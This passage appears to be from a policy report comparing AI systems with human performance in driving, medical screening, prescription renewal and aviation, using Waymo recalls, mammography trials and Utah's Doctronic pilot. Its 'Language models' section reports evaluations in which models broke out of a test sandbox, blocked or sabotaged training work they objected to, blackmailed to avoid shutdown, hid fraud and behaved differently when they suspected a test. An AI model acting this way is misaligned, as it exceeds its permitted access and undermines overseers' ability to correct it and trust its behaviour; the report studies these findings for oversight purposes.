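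American drivers average about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or about three in 271 million. If a fleet had one death over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, and with two deaths it would be 2.3. A fleet could therefore have fewer deaths than expected, and we still couldn't conclude that it was safer. The crashes that IIHS studied included no deaths, but 50 million miles is far too short a distance for that to mean much.

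How many more miles it would take depends on how much safer the cars are. If they cause 80% fewer deaths than average drivers, about 570 million miles would probably be enough, because the fleet would probably have two deaths or fewer over a distance in which average drivers would have had about six. If they cause only 20% fewer, it would take more than 10 billion miles. A large advantage would therefore become clear fairly soon, unless the software changed so much that the earlier miles no longer counted. But a regulator could wait decades to find out whether a new competitor is slightly better or slightly worse than human drivers.

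### Data that would settle the dispute

Companies already have records that could resolve much of the uncertainty. NHTSA could require every company to report its mileage by city, road type, time of day and software version, and whether a person was supervising the car. IIHS wants better national data on mileage and crashes, partly because reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. Counting airbag deployments and injuries the same way for human and automated drivers would remove many of the arguments about minor bumps.

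Crash totals would still leave out some dangerous behaviour, such as illegally passing school buses, which led Waymo to recall its software. To judge cases like the one in Santa Monica, investigators need video and sensor records from before the danger appeared, and outside researchers need to be able to run the attentive-driver model with different approach speeds.

The largest gap is in the data on human drivers. Insurers and researchers already record some people's driving with phones and in-car devices. With permission, they could select trips by sober, attentive drivers who kept to the speed limit on the same streets as the robotaxis, and count the crashes. If such drivers crashed at two thirds of the rate IIHS found, 37 million miles of recorded driving would include about 100 crashes. That would be enough to replace the table's invented figures with a measured one, though a separate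 estimate for each city would need more miles.

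## Are AI systems cheaper to fix than people?

The fixability argument assumes that a developer can correct a fault in an AI system more cheaply than anyone can correct the same fault in people. A correction takes four steps:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone finds its cause.
3. A change removes the fault without causing new ones.
4. The change reaches every copy of the system, or every person who does the work.

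Software has an obvious advantage at the last step, spreading a correction. But the earlier steps can be as hard for software as for people, and spreading a correction quickly does no good if the correction doesn't work.

### A biased health algorithm

Mullainathan's main example of an easily corrected system was the algorithm that chose American patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's risk scores with the health records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the extra care automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider the others above the 55th percentile.

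At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. In a simulation where equally sick patients had the same chance of selection, the share of automatically selected patients who were black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Noticing the bias was the hardest step. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients later cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. The Society of Actuaries had tested the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, on how well they predicted costs, which could not reveal the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as data on the patients' later health.

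Those records made the cause fairly easy to find. Care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer changed what the algorithm predicted, from future cost to an index that combined cost and health, but kept its inputs and training method. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

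The change involved a trade-off between finding the sickest patients and finding the most expensive ones. In a separate experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues trained one algorithm to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions. The 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the first algorithm and 12.1% under the second. Their share of active chronic conditions rose from 10.5% to 14.8%, and the proportion who were black rose from 14.1% to 26.7%.

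The 84% reduction came from a prototype. When the study appeared, the manufacturer and the researchers only planned to include the improvement in a future version. Correcting this product also would not correct the algorithms that other companies and hospitals had built to predict costs.

The study also shows that relying on doctors to catch the algorithm's mistakes would have left most of the bias in place. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. By that measure, the doctors achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement, although administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

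### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, so some cars calculated that they were in the school bus's way and moved off.

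Koopman warns that a good safety record may not last if an update introduces a serious problem. The update that caused this fault was on cars across Waymo's fleet by mid-September. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles between then and when Waymo finished installing a correction.

Waymo then completed the four steps quickly, at least on paper. Its monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

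Before deciding on a formal recall in December, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. It went ahead with the recall even though people commit the same offence. A best achievable standard would require that decision for a fault this cheap to correct.

But the violations continued. The Austin school district's lawyer wrote to Waymo on 20 November that five had occurred since the company's letter of 5 November, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had counted 20 by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January. Some of the cars in the November violations may not have received the update yet, but that cannot explain the violations in January. The district asked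 Waymo to stop operating at the times when children travel to and from school. Waymo considered its corrections sufficient and refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, which happened in Austin on 12 January. A Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a school bus and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

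The November update may well have fixed the fault it targeted, but it could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Waymo could train its assistants better, which means correcting people, or redesign the car so that one wrong answer is not enough to send it past a bus.

NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025. In November 2026 it opened a second, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

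Those facts do not prove that the update failed. Suppose the cars committed 10 violations a month for two months before the update and 4 a month for six months after it. Most of the violations, 24 of 44, would have come after the update, even though it cut the monthly rate by 60%. Judging the update requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after it. NHTSA treats even the total number of incidents as confidential and leaves it out of its public filing.

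The case also matters for the earlier comparison between correcting a fault before launch and correcting it afterwards, which depends on how long the failures continue. Waymo installed its update within eight weeks of the first known case, but if the citations only stopped in March, the correction took more than five months.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has found a second fault harder to correct. The fault resembles Burton's hypothetical car that endangers motorway construction workers. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones in more than a dozen incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). The company paused freeway trips and updated the software.

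After freeway trips resumed, Waymo had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Two days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the cars had kept entering active construction zones despite corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The regulator acted without waiting for a collision, despite Waymo's low overall crash rate.

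At the end of November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars over the closed lanes. After five months it still had no fix for that fault, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. On the same day it issued a recall for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them, a fault it had fixed before filing the notice.

Waymo could still use software to take every car off the freeways before it knew how to correct the fault, though this meant slower trips and lost business. A regulator can therefore ask for a restriction immediately, even when it cannot reasonably ask for a quick correction.

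### Language models

A fault in a large language model is usually a tendency, such as ignoring a restriction in some fraction of cases. Waymo could reverse a single rule, the priority its cars gave to clearing the way, but the developer of a language model has to train it differently and then run many tests to estimate how often the fault still occurs.

Such training can make a large difference. Anthropic tested its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This 92% reduction is a larger proportional improvement than the health algorithm's.

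However, a new version is not always better than the last. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in charge of a simulated research project at an AI company. The project would train another model in a way the tested model had objected to on welfare grounds. The researchers counted how often each model blocked or altered the work without permission. The Claude models always told the team when they did this. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated using Lynch and colleagues' method.

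| Model | Unauthorised interventions in 20 runs | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 43% to 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3% to 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 11% to 47% |

The fall between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance. The behaviour may have partly returned in Opus 4.8, but 20 runs are too few to tell. Distinguishing a true rate of 10% from one of 25% would take about 100 runs of each model. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying it on Opus 4.5, so later models may have done better because its details were less likely to trigger the behaviour in them.

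A developer can also correct the behaviour that a test measures without correcting similar behaviour. Anthropic reported substantial progress on an earlier set of tests in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. When Lynch and colleagues then searched more widely, they found models from several companies secretly changing code, mislabelling records and helping to hide fraud. A developer who finds one fault in a language model still knows little about how many others it has.

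### When a model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Suppose a model breaks out of the sandbox in 39% of runs when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in about 92% of runs, the measured rate is 8% × 39%, or about 3.1%. The whole improvement between the two versions could therefore come from the model getting better at recognising tests, with no other change.

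This is an extreme case, and suspicion does not always improve behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs in the research project scenario, more than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues consider these too few runs to show much about whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

Excluding runs in which a model voices suspicion does not solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Better evidence would come from tests that closely copy real work, and from monitoring real use to see whether the behaviour becomes rarer there too. The monitoring has to be thorough, since a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks can still occur every day in a widely used model.

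The last of the four steps depends on how the developer releases the model. The developer can withdraw an old version that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Evidence on correcting people

Training people often achieves little. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai et al., 2016) tested nine short exercises on more than 6,000 students. All nine reduced implicit bias immediately, but none had an effect several hours to several days later. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker et al., 2005) combined the results of randomised trials and found that drivers who took a course had about 2% fewer crashes than those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

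Changing how people work can improve their results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009), surgical teams in eight hospitals ran through a short list of checks at each operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

Surgical checklists are as easy to copy as software, but their benefit did not spread as easily. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 hospitals that adopted checklists under a provincial policy. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could be chance, and complications hardly changed. The earlier study of eight hospitals had no control group, so the checklist may have been less effective there than it seemed. Many Ontario teams may also have ticked the boxes without changing what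 they did, whereas a car that receives a software update runs the new software.

These results support the premise that people are costly to correct, but the comparison is a little unfair to them because driving courses try to make people better drivers in general, while Waymo's update dealt with one known error. A taxi company that found its drivers entering closed lanes could tell them to stop doing so, and most would know how to apply that on any freeway. Rivers points out that people already obey a police officer's signal fairly reliably. But the five drivers who passed the bus in Austin presumably knew the law, so reminding them of it might not have helped.

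### When the premise holds

Software is most clearly cheaper to fix than people when the fault comes from one identifiable design choice, the developer can measure the result in existing records, and the developer controls every copy. The case for a cost advantage is weakest when a failure has several causes, when situations vary as much as freeway construction zones do, or when the developer can only estimate the model's tendency to fail from tests that it may distinguish from real use. In those cases, a regulator has little reason to accept a promise to correct the fault after launch, and more reason to restrict the system until the failures stop.

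Developers would have to publish more than the date of each update to show how often AI systems are cheaper to fix than people. The most useful figure is each software version's failure rate, such as violations per stopped school bus encountered. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to support a claim of fewer than one violation per 1,000 buses. Regulators could also record how many faults came from earlier updates and what each correction cost, including monitoring and testing.

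School buses would be a good place to compare the two kinds of correction. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, whether a person or software is driving. A school district with such cameras could count robotaxi violations per stop before and after a software update, and human drivers' violations per stop before and after a publicity campaign or an increase in fines. Dividing the cost of each measure by the number of violations it prevented would show whether robotaxis or human drivers were cheaper to correct.

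## What would the patient get otherwise? Evidence from medicine

In medicine, the alternative to an AI system may be two specialists, one specialist, a general practitioner or nobody, whereas the alternative to self-driving software is a human driver. Suppose that out of 100 patients with a disease, two specialists working together would find 75, one specialist 68 and a general practitioner 40. An AI system that finds 70 does better than everyone except the pair. For patients who would otherwise see nobody, even a system that found 10 would be an improvement, provided its false alarms did less harm than those 10 diagnoses did good.

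### Sweden's breast screening trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every breast screening scan, but a shortage of experienced readers makes this hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could take over part of the work without missing more cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to AI-supported reading or to two radiologists.

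In the AI group, software first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist read the scans with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped them spot suspicious areas. Its role was advisory, since a radiologist still looked at every scan.

The table combines the trial's main results with group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* and detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of healthy women it cleared.

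| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The higher sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000. Without AI, many of the additional cancers would therefore have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding a slow cancer early can save a life, but treating one that would never have caused symptoms does harm. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, which is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. In the AI group it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If interval cancers had not fallen at all, sensitivity would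 still have risen to about 78%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which detecting more harmless cancers does not lower. The AI group had 12% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. It also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

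### The non-inferiority margin

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than reading by two radiologists, a margin fixed beforehand. The ratio of 1.55 to 1.76 is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading met this standard because the top of the interval is below 1.20.

The AI passed narrowly. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the AI would have failed if the margin had been 10%. The researchers would have needed about 570,000 women to show that a 12% reduction was not just chance.

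A margin of 20% allows up to 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,800 or so. Whether that is acceptable depends on what patients get in return. Here the radiologists had 44.2% less reading to do, which matters in a country that is short of them. Choosing the margin requires a judgement, which statistics can't provide, about how much possible harm such benefits are worth.

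Under a best achievable standard, we would also have to consider keeping both radiologists and adding the AI. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, this combination did better than two radiologists alone. But it saves no reading time. Cutting double reading by 44.2% saves about 0.88 readings per woman. If keeping those readings would find one more cancer per 10,000 women, an invented figure, radiologists would have to do about 8,800 more readings for that one cancer. A health service might help more people by using those hours to shorten the wait for biopsies.

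### Where one radiologist reads each scan

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each scan. One reader probably misses more cancers than two, so the Swedish arrangement would have an easier baseline to beat there and would probably improve detection by more than it does in Sweden. But it would increase the workload instead of reducing it. Two readings less 44.2% is about 1.12 readings per scan, 12% more than a single reading.

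A country where only one radiologist reads each scan might instead give that radiologist AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study of this arrangement, in which radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it. The Swedish trial would be poor evidence for replacing the only radiologist with AI, because a person read every scan. ScreenTrustCAD is more relevant because it tested AI alone, which found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, with a plausible range of 93% to 104%. However, those figures only count cancers found at screening, so they don't show how many dangerous ones the AI missed.

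Even the standard of "one radiologist" depends on which radiologist is chosen. *ESR Essentials* reports that an AI system working alone outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. A hospital whose radiologists are among the other 39% could make its patients worse off by replacing them with a system that outperforms the average radiologist.

### A test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, usually without early symptoms. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for detecting this damage. Staff at a general practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year, without a doctor having to interpret the photographs.

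The FDA required the software to meet preset accuracy thresholds, not to match practising eye doctors. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on people with diabetes in ten primary care clinics. An expert reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and its grades counted as the truth. The software achieved 87.2% sensitivity against a threshold of 85%, and 90.7% specificity against a threshold of 82.5%. The plausible range for sensitivity went down to about 82%, so the true figure could be below the threshold.

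A fixed target avoids arguments about which doctor to compare a system with. It also prevents a system from passing just because doctors are bad at the task. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33% to 73% of the cases that such a reading centre would find. A system with 75% sensitivity would have beaten all of these specialists and still missed a quarter of the cases.

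However, the thresholds don't measure what care patients would get otherwise. The FDA estimated that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. Suppose 100 patients have the eye disease, and half of them see an eye doctor who finds every case. The doctor finds 50 cases. If all 100 take the test at their general practice instead, the software finds about 87. It finds about 44 cases among the patients who would have seen nobody, but misses about 6 that the doctor would have found. The obvious answer is to offer the test to patients who skip their eye appointments and encourage the rest to keep going, especially as an eye doctor also checks for diseases the software does not look for.

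### Comparators in medical device law

There was no earlier device to compare IDx-DR with, so it went through a route for new types of device. Most AI devices in America go through a different route, called 510(k) clearance. The maker must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and it must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

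Like the French GAMAB rule, this test compares new products with existing ones, so a new product may never be compared with people. Once the FDA had authorised IDx-DR, a rival eye test called EyeArt could use it as a predicate, and EyeArt obtained clearance in 2020. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the 510(k) process as "focused on equivalence, not safety".

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is closer to a best achievable standard. Makers must reduce risks "as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Suppose a screening system could find one more cancer per 10,000 women if it were set to flag more scans, but would also recall 300 more healthy women for tests. The maker may leave the setting alone if those recalls would do more harm than the extra diagnosis would do good. The maker could not rely on that argument if better software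 could find the same cancer without the extra recalls. The rule's wording is stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost.

European makers must also consider the alternative treatments currently available when they evaluate a device. A regulator therefore has to ask both whether the maker could have made the device safer and what patients would get without it.

### How quality can fall one approval at a time

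Non-inferiority testing can let small losses add up when each new system is compared with the last one. If screening by two radiologists leaves 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and each new system is 10% worse than the one it replaces, the rate rises with every replacement.

| System | Interval cancers per 1,000 | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
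| First | 1.94 | 10% worse | 10% worse |
| Second | 2.13 | 10% worse | 21% worse |
| Third | 2.34 | 10% worse | 33% worse |
| Fourth | 2.58 | 10% worse | 46% worse |

Each system is within 20% of its predecessor, but every system after the first is outside the margin that the first had to meet. The baseline drifts in the same way when AI developers compare their safeguards with those of a careless rival.

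A trial like Sweden's, with about 53,000 women in each group, offers some protection. A system that was really 10% worse would have only about a 9% chance of passing, and even one exactly as good as two radiologists would pass only about a quarter of the time. A long series of systems, each worse than the last, is therefore unlikely if each one has to pass such a trial. The danger is greater where approval requires less evidence, and many devices obtain 510(k) clearance without a clinical trial.

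Such a chain can get long. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the predicates of one artificial hip back through 95 devices over more than five decades. The maker recalled the hip in 2010, after about one in eight patients had needed another operation within five years.

Regulators can prevent the drift by comparing every new system with the original standard, or with the best system in use, rather than with its immediate predecessor. For breast screening, that might mean still sending a random sample of scans to two radiologists after most hospitals have switched to AI, because otherwise nobody will know how well two radiologists would have done.

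### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to do this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

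A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system looks up the prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illnesses. It then either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must maintain "clinical equivalency with traditional care pathways". The agreement lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets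 no threshold for any of them, so the pilot is in effect a non-inferiority test without a margin.

The proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care appointments, in which Doctronic's AI and the clinician gave the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. But handling a new complaint in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether an old treatment is still right, which is what a renewal requires.

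### What the agreement figures show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, the physician wanted more information, so a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions not to renew and considered the other 31% too cautious.

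Out of 1,000 requests, then, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and neither physician would be satisfied with about 22. If the AI worked alone, all 720 would go to the pharmacy.

The 97% figure is generous, because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. Suppose the second had reviewed every case and, like the first, questioned 9% of the recommendations, including the 3% that neither approved. Only 85% would then have had both physicians' approval. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a better comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

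Even perfect agreement between the AI and the reviewing physicians would not prove that the AI was right, because the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the physician would not know about it either. Physicians also do not always correct a system's errors, as the biased health-risk algorithm showed. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if outside doctors re-interviewed some of the patients.

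Agreement also provides little evidence about rare harm. If none of the 250 patients in the first phase were seriously harmed, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm would be 1.2% by the rule of three, or about 1 in 80. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases were seriously harmed, it would be about 1 in 400.

### The dispute over medical records

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it was running. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed physician was still reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met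 the standard of care.

That is a good reason to allow the first phase, in which the AI only advises. It doesn't help decide whether the AI should later act as an agent.

The main technical dispute is about medical records. The database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't show blood tests, blood pressure or a doctor's notes. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring the full record and argued that this would hold the AI to a standard that several ordinary ways of getting a refill do not meet. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider.

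The office acknowledges that this comparison is weak. A pharmacist may know the customer, an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term treatment. An emergency refill is also a stopgap, while a patient could use the AI repeatedly. According to the memorandum, the pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the same document includes a proposal to require blood tests for the diuretic chlorthalidone and several drugs that prevent clots, all of which were on the approved list.

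The office decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, but should let them decline both. It rejected a stricter option, which would have required one or the other. Patients without a doctor could still have used the free appointment, so only those who declined both would have lost access. A best achievable standard would favour the stricter option if retrieving a record takes little effort and often changes the decision. Nobody has published evidence on how often records change the decision.

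The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and deleting a term of service under which Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state's slides list one drug's removal and clearer liability terms among the pilot's changes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled who is responsible for such a system's mistakes. Another critic, quoted by Drug Topics (2026), worries that a patient's regular doctor would not learn of a renewal without looking for it.

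### Should Utah let the AI work alone?

The case for going ahead is that some patients would otherwise go without their medicine. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, a commentary on the pilot, Mello points out that many people face physical or cost barriers to seeing a physician, and that many long-term prescriptions change little over time. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines. Doctronic attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including cost. Utah has about 1% of the American population, so its share of the deaths linked to those difficulties would be fewer than 400 a year. Easier renewals could prevent at most that many, because many of these patients can't afford the drug or have other reasons for stopping.

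About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed it among the state's pilots in October. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing and can be extended once by up to 12 months. It was signed in October 2025, so the pilot needed an extension to continue into November 2026, unless the parties count from the January launch.

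For the next phase, Doctronic's agreement requires a physician to review every decision for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases. If the AI made a dangerous error in 1 of every 200 cases, full review would probably find about five, while a 10% sample would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

Utah has moved on to harder tasks. In October it added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that all three could eventually operate without human review.

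The present evidence gives the state good reason to continue the first phase but little basis for ending physician review. The state could treat the drugs separately, since mistakenly renewing an allergy tablet usually does far less harm than mistakenly renewing a blood thinner. It could also set the missing margin before it sees more results, for example by limiting how far the AI's unsafe renewals, as judged by outside physicians, can exceed those of ordinary clinics.

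### Evidence that would favour each comparator

A human baseline is most convincing when researchers have measured what patients would otherwise get. Utah could offer the service to a random half of the patients who ask for it and follow both halves for a year, recording missed doses, hospital admissions and harmful drug reactions. If most patients who weren't offered the service ran out of medicine, the AI could help without being as good as a careful doctor, but it would need to be that good if most of them got a renewal from their own doctor within a few days.

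The best achievable standard would be better supported if trials compared a system with and without a safeguard and found that the safeguard prevented a lot of harm with little added burden. Utah could require a random half of patients with retrievable records to share them, and count how many renewals physicians then stop. A screening programme could send a random sample of low-risk scans to a second radiologist and count the additional dangerous cancers found.

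A fixed target needs a trustworthy way to establish the right answer, such as the reading centre for diabetic eyes. The case for a fixed target would be stronger if systems that met it in a trial continued to meet it in ordinary clinics, with older cameras and less experienced staff. Regulators could check this by sending a sample of each clinic's photographs to the reading centre every year. Prescription renewals have no equivalent of the reading centre yet, because two competent doctors may disagree about a renewal and neither finds out what would have happened to the patient under the opposite decision.

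## Can a standard far above human performance be met? Evidence from aviation

Airliner manufacturers have worked to a fixed target for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts the limit at about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is higher for less serious failures.

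| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

### Where one in a billion came from

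British regulators worked out the figure from their standard for Concorde in the 1960s. Aircraft of the time had about one severe accident per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents. They therefore allowed an aircraft's systems a combined total of one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. It was impractical to check this total one hazard at a time, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each an equal share of the total, or one per billion flight hours.

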